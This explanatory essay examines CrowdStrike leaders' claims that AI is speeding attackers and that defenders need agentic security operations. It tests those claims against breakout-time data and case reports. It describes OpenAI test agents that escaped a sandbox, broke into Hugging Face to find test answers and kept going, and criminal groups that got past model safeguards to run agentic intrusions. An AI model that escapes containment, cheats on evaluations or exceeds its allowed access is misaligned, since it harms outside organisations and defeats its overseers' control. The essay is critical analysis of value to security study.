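# George Kurtz and Adam Meyers on the AI cyber arms race

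## Who are George Kurtz and Adam Meyers, and what do they mean by an AI arms race?

George Kurtz and Adam Meyers are executives at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company in Austin, Texas. Kurtz co-founded the company and is its chief executive. Meyers runs Counter Adversary Operations, the group that tracks hackers and looks for them on customers' networks. Both describe computer security today as an AI arms race, in which attackers use AI to work faster and defenders can keep up only by using AI too.

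Kurtz has worked in security for more than thirty years, according to *George Kurtz*, CrowdStrike's biography of him. He started Foundstone, an early specialist in incident response (investigating a break-in and getting the intruder out). The antivirus maker McAfee bought Foundstone in 2004, and Kurtz later became McAfee's worldwide chief technology officer, according to the World Economic Forum's *George Kurtz*. He also co-wrote *Hacking Exposed*, a best-selling security book. Meyers told Cyber Magazine (2025) that he joined CrowdStrike at its launch and built its intelligence programme from scratch. CrowdStrike formed his current group in 2023 by merging the intelligence team with its threat hunters, the analysts who search customers' systems for intruders. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s evolution in counter-adversary operations* (2023), the company merged the teams because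 attackers were getting faster and the two needed to exchange information more quickly.

CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, a set of security services that companies subscribe to. A small program called the sensor runs on each of a customer's laptops, servers and cloud machines. It reports activity to CrowdStrike, whose software and analysts look for signs of an attack and try to stop it. The company also sells intelligence about hacking groups and sends in people after a breach. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscription contracts, reached $6.26 billion in the latest quarter, according to *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026).

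The sensors also provide much of what Kurtz and Meyers know. In June 2023 CrowdStrike's chief scientist, Sven Krasser, said in SiliconANGLE's *AI vs. adversaries* (2023) that the company was receiving over two trillion events a day. Analysts have spent more than a decade labelling the threats they find in this data, and the company now follows more than 280 named hacking groups. Few organisations can see so much, but the data comes from CrowdStrike's own customers and the victims who call the company in, and outsiders cannot inspect the raw data.

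In July 2024 a faulty update to the Falcon sensor crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. One update could do this because the sensor has deep access to the computers it monitors for intruders. According to the television host Jim Cramer in Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer on CrowdStrike Stock Decline*, Kurtz then visited about a hundred customers in about a hundred days, and by mid-November the share price was back above its earlier level.

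### How an intrusion works

Attackers first have to get into a system, sometimes by exploiting a flaw in a program but very often by logging in as somebody else. Meyers said in 2023 that the usual attack a year earlier had started with a Word document carrying malicious code, but that attackers were now stealing or buying logins and then looking like any other employee. By 2025, 81% of intrusions involved no malicious software, according to *What’s powering the ‘Steroid Era’ of cybercrime?*, a CyberScoop podcast episode with Meyers.

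The first machine or account an attacker gets into is rarely the one they want, so they spread to others in the same organisation, which security people call lateral movement. CrowdStrike's best-known statistic, breakout time, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Once intruders reach what they want, spies copy documents, while criminals steal money or data, or install ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. CrowdStrike calls hacking for money eCrime.

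One eCrime group, SCATTERED SPIDER, goes through all of these stages. (CrowdStrike calls criminal groups SPIDER, Chinese groups PANDA, Russian groups BEAR and North Korean groups CHOLLIMA.) Its members phone a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and get the password reset. They then get around the second login check and move through the company's cloud systems and online software. None of these steps requires AI. In one case the group went from first access to ransomware in under 24 hours, according to HSToday's *Adversaries Weaponize and Target AI at Scale According to Threat Hunting Report*.

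Analysts in a security operations centre, or SOC, are supposed to catch these attacks. They watch the organisation's systems, sort real alerts from false ones, and respond, for instance by disabling an account or cutting a machine off from the network. In CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC* (2025), Kurtz compares them to firefighters who run from one alert to the next, with each analyst handling one threat at a time.

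An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) connected to tools, so that it can choose and carry out a series of steps. While a chatbot might explain how to list the accounts on a network, an agent can run the command, read the result and decide what to try next. An attacker can point an agent at a victim's network, and a security operations center (SOC) can give one an alert to investigate. Many companies also use agents for office work and give them access to files and business systems.

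### Three claims in one phrase

When Kurtz and Meyers talk about an AI arms race they are making three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The first is that AI speeds up attackers. Kurtz usually adds that it increases their number, because people with little skill can now carry out attacks that once took an expert.

A second claim is that the AI systems companies use become targets. CrowdStrike's press release for its 2026 Global Threat Report described attackers who used malicious prompts to get legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency (CrowdStrike, 2026). Other attackers broke in through flaws in the platforms companies use to build AI, or published fake AI servers that posed as trusted services. This would be a problem even if AI didn't make hackers faster, because the tools are new software with access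 to valuable things, and attackers have always targeted such software.

The last claim is that defenders need AI to respond in time. Kurtz's answer is the agentic SOC, in which AI agents do much of the investigating and responding under human direction. The need for AI doesn't follow from the first claim, because if intruders mostly get in with stolen logins, stricter help desks and better login checks might stop fast attackers as well as slow ones. Meyers gave similar advice in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike stresses scaling AI for defense as adversaries weaponize new tools* (2025), where he urged companies to harden their identity systems and cloud environments while also arguing for using AI at scale.

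In a race, each side reacts to the other, and the same interview contains a good example that doesn't involve AI. Meyers said that once companies had put detection software on their laptops, attackers didn't try very hard to beat it and instead moved to stolen identities and devices that the security team doesn't manage.

### How the framing changed

Kurtz was using the phrase "arms race" by 1 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. He told Jim Cramer on CNBC that states were already trying generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request) against computer defences, and added that "it's an arms race, and we think we're positioned well", according to NBC Chicago's *CrowdStrike CEO Calls Generative A.I. an ‘Arms Race’*. That September, at CrowdStrike's annual conference, Fal.Con, he predicted that AI would bring massive changes to the threats companies face,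 according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2023* (2023). Meyers also talked about attackers' speed at the conference, but he attributed it to stolen logins.

Kurtz and Meyers sound most different in early 2024, when they both discussed, within weeks of each other, how much generative AI was helping attackers. CrowdStrike had just concluded in its annual report, covering 2023, that its analysts "rarely observed" such help. Meyers gave more detail in CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024). He said hacking groups were experimenting with generative AI, but not to write malicious software or exploit flaws. A typical request was for a short script to pull user identities out of a Microsoft cloud account. His analysts had recovered some scripts with comments that looked like they were written by a language model.

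In March Kurtz told CNBC that generative AI brought the ability to "create more adversaries with lower skill levels" who operate at a much higher level, as NBC Miami reported. He expected a "battle of AI in the future". Kurtz mostly predicts where AI will lead, while Meyers mostly reports what a particular group did. Their statements are compatible, since Kurtz was describing an ability and, in part, the future. But a viewer would probably have concluded that AI was already producing many capable criminals, when Meyers's evidence for 2023 was a handful of small scripts.

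Over the next year the evidence grew and Meyers's language got stronger. In *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations*, CrowdStrike still judged attackers' use of AI in 2024 "largely iterative and experimental", though by then it had real cases, including a ransomware group that had used a script written by a language model to destroy data on victims' machines. In the press release for the same annual report, CrowdStrike (2025) quoted Meyers in much bolder terms, on the "rapid weaponization of AI-powered deception". His quotations in press releases tend to sound more like Kurtz than his interviews do.

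The Threat Hunting Report of August 2025 combined the first two claims. Its main case was FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members get jobs at foreign companies under false names. They used AI to write their CVs, disguise themselves in video interviews and do the work once hired. The report also covered attacks on the tools companies use to build AI agents. Meyers now said that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for intruders, as Kurtz had said on television the year before.

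At Fal.Con in September 2025, Kurtz gave a keynote on the rise of the agentic SOC, and Meyers gave one titled "AI as a Weapon" (CrowdStrike, *Fal.Con 2025*, 2025). Kurtz told SiliconANGLE (2025) that attacks which once took weeks now took seconds and that the traditional SOC could not keep up. Meyers was more modest a day later, saying that an attacker only has to get lucky once and that AI provides the speed and scale to keep trying. (CrowdStrike sponsored SiliconANGLE's coverage of the conference but had no editorial control.) On 26 September Kurtz published a written version of his speech, which contains all three claims and a section headed "The AI Arms Race is Real".

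By January 2026, the phrase was associated more with the company than with either man. CrowdStrike held a session called "The AI Arms Race" in Davos during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting (CrowdStrike, 2026). The listed speaker was its chief privacy officer, Drew Bagley. Meyers had a separate briefing on hacking groups, and Kurtz had a panel on AI in business.

Meyers explicitly adopted the phrase on 24 February 2026, in the release for the new Global Threat Report: "This is an AI arms race." He cited breakout time as the clearest sign. The release also covered what CrowdStrike calls AI-enabled adversaries, groups that use AI somewhere in their work but not necessarily in every attack. One was Russia's FANCY BEAR, whose LameHug malware queried a language model while collecting documents. Cyber Daily noted that CrowdStrike had not found that this made the malware more effective.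 Meyers was still cautious about individual cases like this one. In a media briefing, he called it another area where AI "can enable" attackers and said he expected more of the same.

Kurtz approached the second claim differently in his keynote at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. Most organisations give their AI agents less oversight than they would give an intern, according to the keynote's abstract, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026). *CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all shipped agentic SOC tools* (2026) noted that CrowdStrike's sensors were by then detecting more than 1,800 different AI applications. An agent with wide access and no supervision can do harm by itself, without a hacker.

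That worry dominated Fal.Con on 1 September 2026. AI agents built by OpenAI had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Kurtz took this as proof that the old ranking of attackers was finished. He said in CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) that the age of the nation state had given way to the "agent state", and that breakout time was "over" as a measure. According to Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Meyers described watching an agent run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes for the Chinese group VAULT PANDA, and named REVENANT SPIDER as a criminal group that had used an agent in an intrusion. CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 such agentic adversaries, groups that let AI agents make decisions and run commands during an intrusion, in the previous thirty days.

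Sam Rubin of Unit 42, part of CrowdStrike's rival Palo Alto Networks, had made a similar claim a week before the keynote. He told reporters that the best AI models had tipped the balance towards attackers, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

Kurtz returned to CNBC on 2 December 2026 and called the threat environment "probably the worst that I've seen in my career". This time he gave a specific example, so the contrast with Meyers is only a tendency. He said a Chinese-made toolkit named Artx lets a user type in which company to break into, then sends out its own agents to do it. He also said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the past month were AI-assisted. Meyers's figure in September was the number of groups that use agents, while Kurtz's was the share of attacks in which AI helped in some way, so the two figures can't be used together to show a trend.

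## Do CrowdStrike's figures show that AI has made attackers faster?

CrowdStrike's figures show that criminals have become much faster, but give little reason to think that AI caused most of the change. Intruders were speeding up for years before they used AI much, and the figures for 2025 don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. The evidence from 2026 is better because CrowdStrike has watched AI agents carry out intrusions. That evidence still consists of individual cases and a few loosely defined counts.

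### How CrowdStrike measures breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time up to lateral movement, so an intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder moved to another machine and the company saw it. The measure excludes an intruder who copies files from the first machine and leaves, however quick the theft was.

The company has published an average since its 2018 report, but not always for the same kinds of intrusion. The first, for 2017, was 1 hour 58 minutes across the incidents CrowdStrike had observed. For 2018 the company also gave separate averages for Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and criminals, using intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and knew who was responsible. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) ranked Russian state hackers fastest, at just under 19 minutes, and criminals slowest, at over nine hours.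 The Russian average was shorter than the 2025 average for criminals, years before ChatGPT was released.

The overall average then rose from 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018 to 9 hours in 2019, although state hackers hadn't slowed down much. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* attributed the rise to a large increase in criminal attacks, which were slower. So the average can change a lot just because the mix of attackers changes.

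CrowdStrike's figure for 2020 was 4 hours 28 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021). A year later, IT World Canada reported a 2021 average of 98 minutes for hands-on eCrime intrusions where CrowdStrike could work out the time, and described it as slightly above the 2020 average. That 2020 average must have been under 98 minutes, which doesn't match the earlier figure, so CrowdStrike had probably changed what it was counting. It's safer to start the series in 2021, because CrowdStrike has labelled every headline figure since then as an eCrime average.

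| Year | Average eCrime breakout time | Change in time | Attackers' use of AI, according to CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | | (before ChatGPT) |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% | (ChatGPT released in late November) |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% | "rarely observed" |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% | "largely iterative and experimental" |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% | mainly improves known techniques |

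### When did the fall begin?

CrowdStrike describes the drop from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed. The calculation is right, because speed is the inverse of time and 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65. But the time fell by only about 40%, and a reader who takes the figure to mean "65% less time" will imagine an average of 17 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) also puts the fall since 2021 at roughly 70%, this time measuring the reduction in minutes. Comparing the two percentages makes it look as if nearly all the change came in 2025. Measured in minutes, the fall was 40% in 2025 and 70% over the whole period.

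Of the 69 minutes that criminals cut from the average after 2021, 50 had gone by 2024, when CrowdStrike still thought attackers were mostly experimenting with AI. The average had been falling by about 21% a year. At that pace it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, and it actually reached 29, which leaves about nine minutes for something new to explain. AI could well be part of it. (I wouldn't lean hard on a trend drawn through four points, but the longer fall plainly started without AI.)

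### What else could explain it?

Stolen logins are an obvious possible explanation for the falling breakout times, since an intruder with an administrator's password can use the administrator's own tools to reach the next machine. CrowdStrike calls an attack malware-free if its first step puts no malicious file on the disk. The malware-free share of its detections rose from 51% in 2020 to 79% in 2024, while breakout times were falling. The share rose only three more percentage points in 2025, so it doesn't explain the especially large drop in breakout times that year.

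Phone scams also make intrusions quick. In its February press release, CrowdStrike introduced the 29-minute average with the words "As AI accelerated attacks" and, in the same item, mentioned an intruder who began taking data within four minutes. The full report identifies the intruder as CHATTY SPIDER, a criminal group that phoned an employee at an American law firm and talked them into granting remote access. CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in its account of the case or in its explanation of the falling average on the same page.

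The mix of criminals may have changed too. PUNK SPIDER, the most active ransomware group of 2025, carried out 198 intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, 134% more than the year before. If a group like that is faster than most, the average breakout time falls as it gets busier, even if no group speeds up. The average also depends on the victims. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that breakout time "isn't a universal metric", because intruders move faster through badly defended networks. The company gives neither a median nor the number of intrusions beside its chart of averages, so these explanations are hard to test.

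The 27-second record is even weaker evidence because it's a single case. An intruder that fast has probably automated the step or prepared it in advance, but ordinary scripts can do that. The 2023 record was already 2 minutes 7 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2024), which also noted that a human was at the keyboard in most attacks.

### What the AI figures count

The headline of the February press release was that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen 89%, but the report's figure is for attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. If a group uses AI to write one script, all its attacks may count, including those made without AI.

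The report contains a clue that CrowdStrike did count this way. A chart of AI threats gives the growth in incidents for four groups, and one of the numbers is 134%, the same as the growth in all of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions. The 89% therefore seems to measure how much busier these groups became. AI may have helped them do more, but busy groups may also be likelier to try new tools, and analysts who see more of a group's attacks have more chances to catch it using AI. (The release garbled another figure as well. A 42% rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure became "42% of vulnerabilities".)

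Total intrusions grew far more slowly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, gives an increase of about 4%, compared with 27% in the previous edition. CrowdStrike had also widened the count to include automated attacks, so if it didn't recount the earlier year the same way, the like-for-like growth was even lower. The company attributes the slowdown to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns. That may be true, but 4% growth doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is multiplying attacks, at least up to June. When CrowdStrike (2026) announced the report, it described AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations" and didn't mention the 4% figure.

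Meyers's count of 26 agentic adversaries in thirty days is more relevant, because it covers groups that let agents act during an intrusion. He told Nicole that this was more than CrowdStrike had tracked in all of the previous year. He didn't define the term or give a total in the interview. CrowdStrike was following more than 290 named groups at the time, so 26 would be about 9% of them, or about 6% if the total includes the roughly 150 activity clusters it hadn't yet named. Some of the increase may come from analysts learning what to look for, but a jump from fewer than 26 in a year to 26 in a month makes real growth seem likely.

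The VAULT PANDA case is the most direct evidence of speed. The agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds, and Meyers said his team watched it learn as it went. An ordinary script can run commands much faster, but it can't read each result and decide what to try next. A person can do that, but couldn't keep up this pace for an hour. Meyers didn't say how long the same job would have taken a skilled human, or how many of the commands were useful. The eCrime average also excludes VAULT PANDA's intrusions, since it is a Chinese state-linked group.

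In December, Kurtz claimed that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked over the past month were AI-assisted. That figure at least has a denominator, but Thoelcke's account of the interview includes no definition of "AI-assisted". An attack might count because an agent ran it, AI translated an email, or the group behind it had used AI before. The true share could also be higher than Kurtz's figure, since attackers can use AI on their own computers without leaving a trace on the victim's.

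He also said that "vulnerabilities discovered" had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year. It isn't clear who found them or what period each count covers. Public catalogues have listed tens of thousands of new software flaws a year since before 2025, so 4,000 can't be the total for a whole year. More importantly, finding a flaw isn't the same as attacking with it, since defenders look for flaws too, and each one they fix leaves attackers one fewer to use.

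The toolkit Kurtz called Artx is probably ARTEX, whose use is better documented. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), a Chinese group used it with DeepSeek and another commercial language model against several high-value targets. Kurtz said 12,000 versions were in use, but we can't tell from that how many break-ins the toolkit has produced.

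### Four groups that used agents

CrowdStrike published more detailed evidence on 21 October 2026, in a study of four hacking groups that used AI agents between May and August. All four left their AI servers open to the internet, so researchers could see which models they used and what the agents did, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek's openly available models, and all four groups got past the models' safeguards.

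The group working in Spanish and English targeted healthcare in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. The targets also included government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. All four groups found ways to let their campaigns run by themselves for fairly long periods.

The Chinese-speaking and the Spanish-and-English-speaking groups had built sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work as an agent. The Russian-speaking and Indonesian-speaking groups had simpler harnesses and less skill, yet they still got into "numerous organizations", according to CrowdStrike, quoted in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). The company concluded that the main limit on such a campaign is the attacker's budget for running the model, not their skill at building the harness. It expects low-skilled hackers to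 become much more dangerous over the next twelve months.

This is good evidence that agents let people with modest skills attack many organisations. It is weaker evidence about speed, because an agent that works unattended saves its owner effort even if each break-in takes just as long. We also can't infer how common the practice is from four groups careless enough to expose their own servers.

### Does every attacker now have the powers of a state?

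Kurtz had gone much further in his Fal.Con keynote seven weeks earlier. He said security companies used to rank attackers in a pyramid, with activists at the bottom, criminals in the middle and states at the top, because only a state could pay for the necessary talent, tools and patience. He argued that anyone can now get those abilities by typing a prompt, so the tiers have disappeared and every attacker is "operating with nation-state capabilities", according to CRN. This is what he meant by the "agent state".

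The October study supports a weaker version of this. Unskilled groups did break into many organisations, but they left their own servers open to strangers, which you wouldn't expect of a capable intelligence service. In February CrowdStrike had written that less skilled attackers often make mistakes with AI because they can't recognise errors in its output, and that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER probably benefit most. Models have improved since then, so that judgement may be out of date. Still, criminals who can now break into a hospital can't necessarily stay hidden for years, as a state can.

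In the same speech, Kurtz said breakout time was "over" because an agent working at the speed of a language model leaves defenders no time to respond. He listed the averages of 62, 48 and 29 minutes, then the record of 27 seconds, which CRN's transcript wrongly gives as 27 minutes. He said CrowdStrike had called that machine speed, but it was really "human speed with better tools". This is hard to reconcile with the February release, in which Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed" and said AI was reducing the time attackers needed. If Kurtz is right, the 29-minute average mostly reflects the speed of human attackers.

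Meyers still cited the 29 minutes and the 27 seconds in an interview that Nicole reported two days after the keynote, but he contrasted them with agents that complete a whole intrusion in minutes. Timing the whole intrusion may be better, because breakout time doesn't capture thefts that involve no lateral movement. CrowdStrike's threat hunters have seen phone scammers take over an account and steal data this way, in one case in under five minutes. But agents still take time to move between machines, and if CrowdStrike stops publishing average breakout time, outsiders will lose the one long series that could show whether agents are speeding criminals up.

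### What other organisations have found

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has measured an even larger change. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which might install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, which doesn't require AI. A statistic about speed can therefore change greatly because criminals have changed how they work together.

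Not all attackers are hurrying, either. The median time intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, which Mandiant attributed largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working under false identities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that voice phishing, the kind of phone scam CHATTY SPIDER used, was the second most common way in, at 11% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify how intruders got in.

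Verizon attributes more of attackers' speed to AI, but at a different stage of an attack. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen logins for the first time. It also said AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. That work happens before the intruder gets in, so the claim could be true even if AI hasn't changed breakout time. Verizon's data came from 2025, before the latest frontier models.

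Similarly, CrowdStrike found that when attackers exploited flaws with public demonstration code in the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it saw took place within 48 hours of the code's release. It doesn't give an earlier figure for comparison, so the number shows that attackers are fast but not how much faster they have become.

Sources agree more about what AI does for attackers than about how much time it saves them. Verizon found that AI mainly helped attackers automate and scale up known techniques, according to Particle.news' *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR Finds Software Flaw Exploits Now Lead Most Breaches* (2026). CrowdStrike had reached much the same conclusion in its February report. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from CrowdStrike's rival Palo Alto Networks, described campaigns in which agents used standard tools to automate intrusions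 across several kinds of system.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body that sells no security products, similarly found in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents were faster and cheaper but not novel, CyberScoop reported. This supports Kurtz and Meyers on the direction of change in late 2026, but it is a judgement about recent attacks, not a measurement comparable with the 29-minute figure.

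## Can AI defend against AI, as Kurtz says?

AI already helps defenders notice intruders and work out what they did. But Kurtz hasn't shown that defenders need fully autonomous agents, or models as powerful as the attackers'. His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts of the break-in support only part of what he said.

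Kurtz argues that attacks now happen faster than people can respond, so the response has to be automatic, and that defenders therefore need agents as capable as the ones attacking them.

Some attacks are too fast for people to stop. Nobody can read an alert, investigate it and disconnect a machine in 27 seconds, the fastest breakout time CrowdStrike recorded in 2025. A well-staffed team might manage it in 29 minutes, the average for criminals. A more basic problem for many teams is that they get too many alerts. They fail to deal with over 40% on a typical day, according to S&P Global (2026), and this has been going on since 2020, well before attackers had AI agents.

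A response within seconds has to be automatic, but it can come from a fixed rule instead of an agent, such as one that locks an account as soon as it does something forbidden. Rules like this cope badly with unusual cases, and an agent that can look into the circumstances might do better. SANS, a security training organisation, also recommends that companies plant fake logins and servers as traps, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones and any use of them is a reliable sign of an intruder.

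Kurtz mostly assumes that defenders need equally capable AI. But a defender's model may only have to detect that an account is behaving strangely, while an attacker's has to find a way in. In October 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* (Bang, 2026), Meyers told South Korean reporters that AI attacks used techniques CrowdStrike had seen before, only faster and in greater volume. He said that software monitoring laptops and servers could still track them.

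Defenders might also need more than equal capability. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for all their systems, while attackers can still afford to use it against one part. The essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, leaves open how much AI will improve attack and how much it will improve defence.

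Speakers at Kurtz's own conference disagreed about whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Kurtz said attackers had frontier AI and defenders didn't. *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined him on stage that day and said defenders were in a "defender's window", a limited period in which they could use advanced AI before attackers caught up. *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Dawn Song, speaking at the RSAC conference in March, expected attackers to have the advantage for four to six years, and defenders after that.

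### How an agentic SOC handles an alert

CrowdStrike presented its plan for the agentic SOC at Fal.Con 2025. According to VentureBeat, the Enterprise Graph would bring together data about a customer's computers, accounts and cloud systems in a form that AI can use. CrowdStrike offered seven ready-made security agents, and customers could build more without writing code, using a tool called Charlotte AI AgentWorks. (Charlotte AI is CrowdStrike's name for its AI assistant and the agents around it.)

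Suppose someone logs in to an accountant's account at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop and starts listing the company's servers. The Falcon sensor reports the activity, and detection software raises an alert. One AI agent judges whether the alert is likely to be real. Another checks which machines the account has touched and whether anyone has recently changed its password. It finds that the help desk reset the password an hour earlier and proposes locking the account and disconnecting the laptop. An analyst, who would run each of these searches in a traditional SOC, reads the findings and approves the containment.

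Putting the approval just before containment makes sense. Until then the agents have only been reading data, so a mistake does little harm, whereas locking the wrong account could stop the payroll. A company might let agents take steps that are easy to undo and keep a person in charge of the rest. S&P Global's analysts similarly think organisations aren't ready for full automation and will keep a person involved for some time, although automatic handling of low-risk, repetitive actions will probably become common.

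Approval is also slow. If an analyst takes ten minutes to review the findings, it hardly matters that the agents produced them in seconds. This delay is the best reason for the full autonomy Kurtz demanded at Fal.Con 2025: "We need full autonomy; it's not optional, it's foundational." In SiliconANGLE's *Three insights you might have missed from theCUBE’s coverage of CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (2025), a collection of interviews from the event, he said CrowdStrike would be the first to build a fully autonomous system.

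Yet Kurtz was much milder when VentureBeat interviewed him after the conference. He said companies don't need "a big bang" from AI, because saving 20 minutes here and 15 minutes there adds up. That is easier to believe, and a company could save that time while people still approved every containment. Saving 15 minutes could decide the outcome against a criminal who needs 29 minutes to spread, but it would make no difference against one who needs 27 seconds, so the case for full autonomy depends on how common the very fast attacks are.

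Fernando Montenegro of the research firm Futurum wrote that the agentic SOC CrowdStrike showed a year later, at Fal.Con 2026, automated detection, triage and investigation but still kept human oversight (Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, according to OpenAI (2026). An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

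The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, using logins left exposed online and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in under 13 hours they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They collected passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories.

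On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

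Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

### Was Kurtz right about it?

Kurtz said at Fal.Con that Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense" (CRN). He is largely right about the damage. The agents had enough access to do great harm for more than a day, but they were looking for test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agents sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agents had done their task by cheating and hadn't gone rogue.

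But Kurtz was wrong to say that "intent stopped the attack". OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity. The attacking agents' goal didn't make them stop, either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

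Kurtz's criticism of the alarms is fair. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected suspicious activity, but nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority. Afterwards the company set up its system to page a responder about serious alerts within minutes, on any day of the week (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Since the agents took hours to spread, an engineer who got such a page on Saturday might have stopped them much sooner. The case doesn't support Kurtz's claim, in the same speech, that attacks by agents leave "no time at all" to respond.

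The refusal he described did happen. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. With that model, Hugging Face worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would have expected.

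This is evidence that AI helps defenders, although it is one company's estimate from one case. The case also weakens Kurtz's conclusion that the real gap was between attackers with frontier AI and defenders without it, because an openly available model, probably weaker at hacking than OpenAI's prototype, was good enough for the investigation. AI had also helped to detect the intrusion by sorting through signals from Hugging Face's security tools. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. OpenAI later provided another solution by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

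OpenAI is a counterexample, because it had the best models in the story and still failed to stop its own agents. One of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have classified the later activity as unsafe, but those safeguards weren't running. AI monitoring might well have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had turned on those safeguards and acted on the warnings.

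Ordinary precautions would have helped as well. noze reported that the agents gained much of their control through one shared account that somebody had mistakenly given far too much access. Willison (2026) noted Hugging Face's view that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, but that agents can try many more paths and replace failed ones faster. Sophos took the incident as early evidence that familiar measures such as limiting access also work against AI attackers. Its view isn't neutral, since it sells security products and competes with CrowdStrike. Kurtz's company was also involved in the incident, having advised OpenAI on it from its early days.

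### SafeMind and the Cyber Superintelligence Lab

Kurtz responded to the gap he saw by building models for defenders. On 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike launched the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, a research group led by Bartley Richardson, formerly of Nvidia. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the lab trains AI on the company's sensor data and its analysts' records of past attacks.

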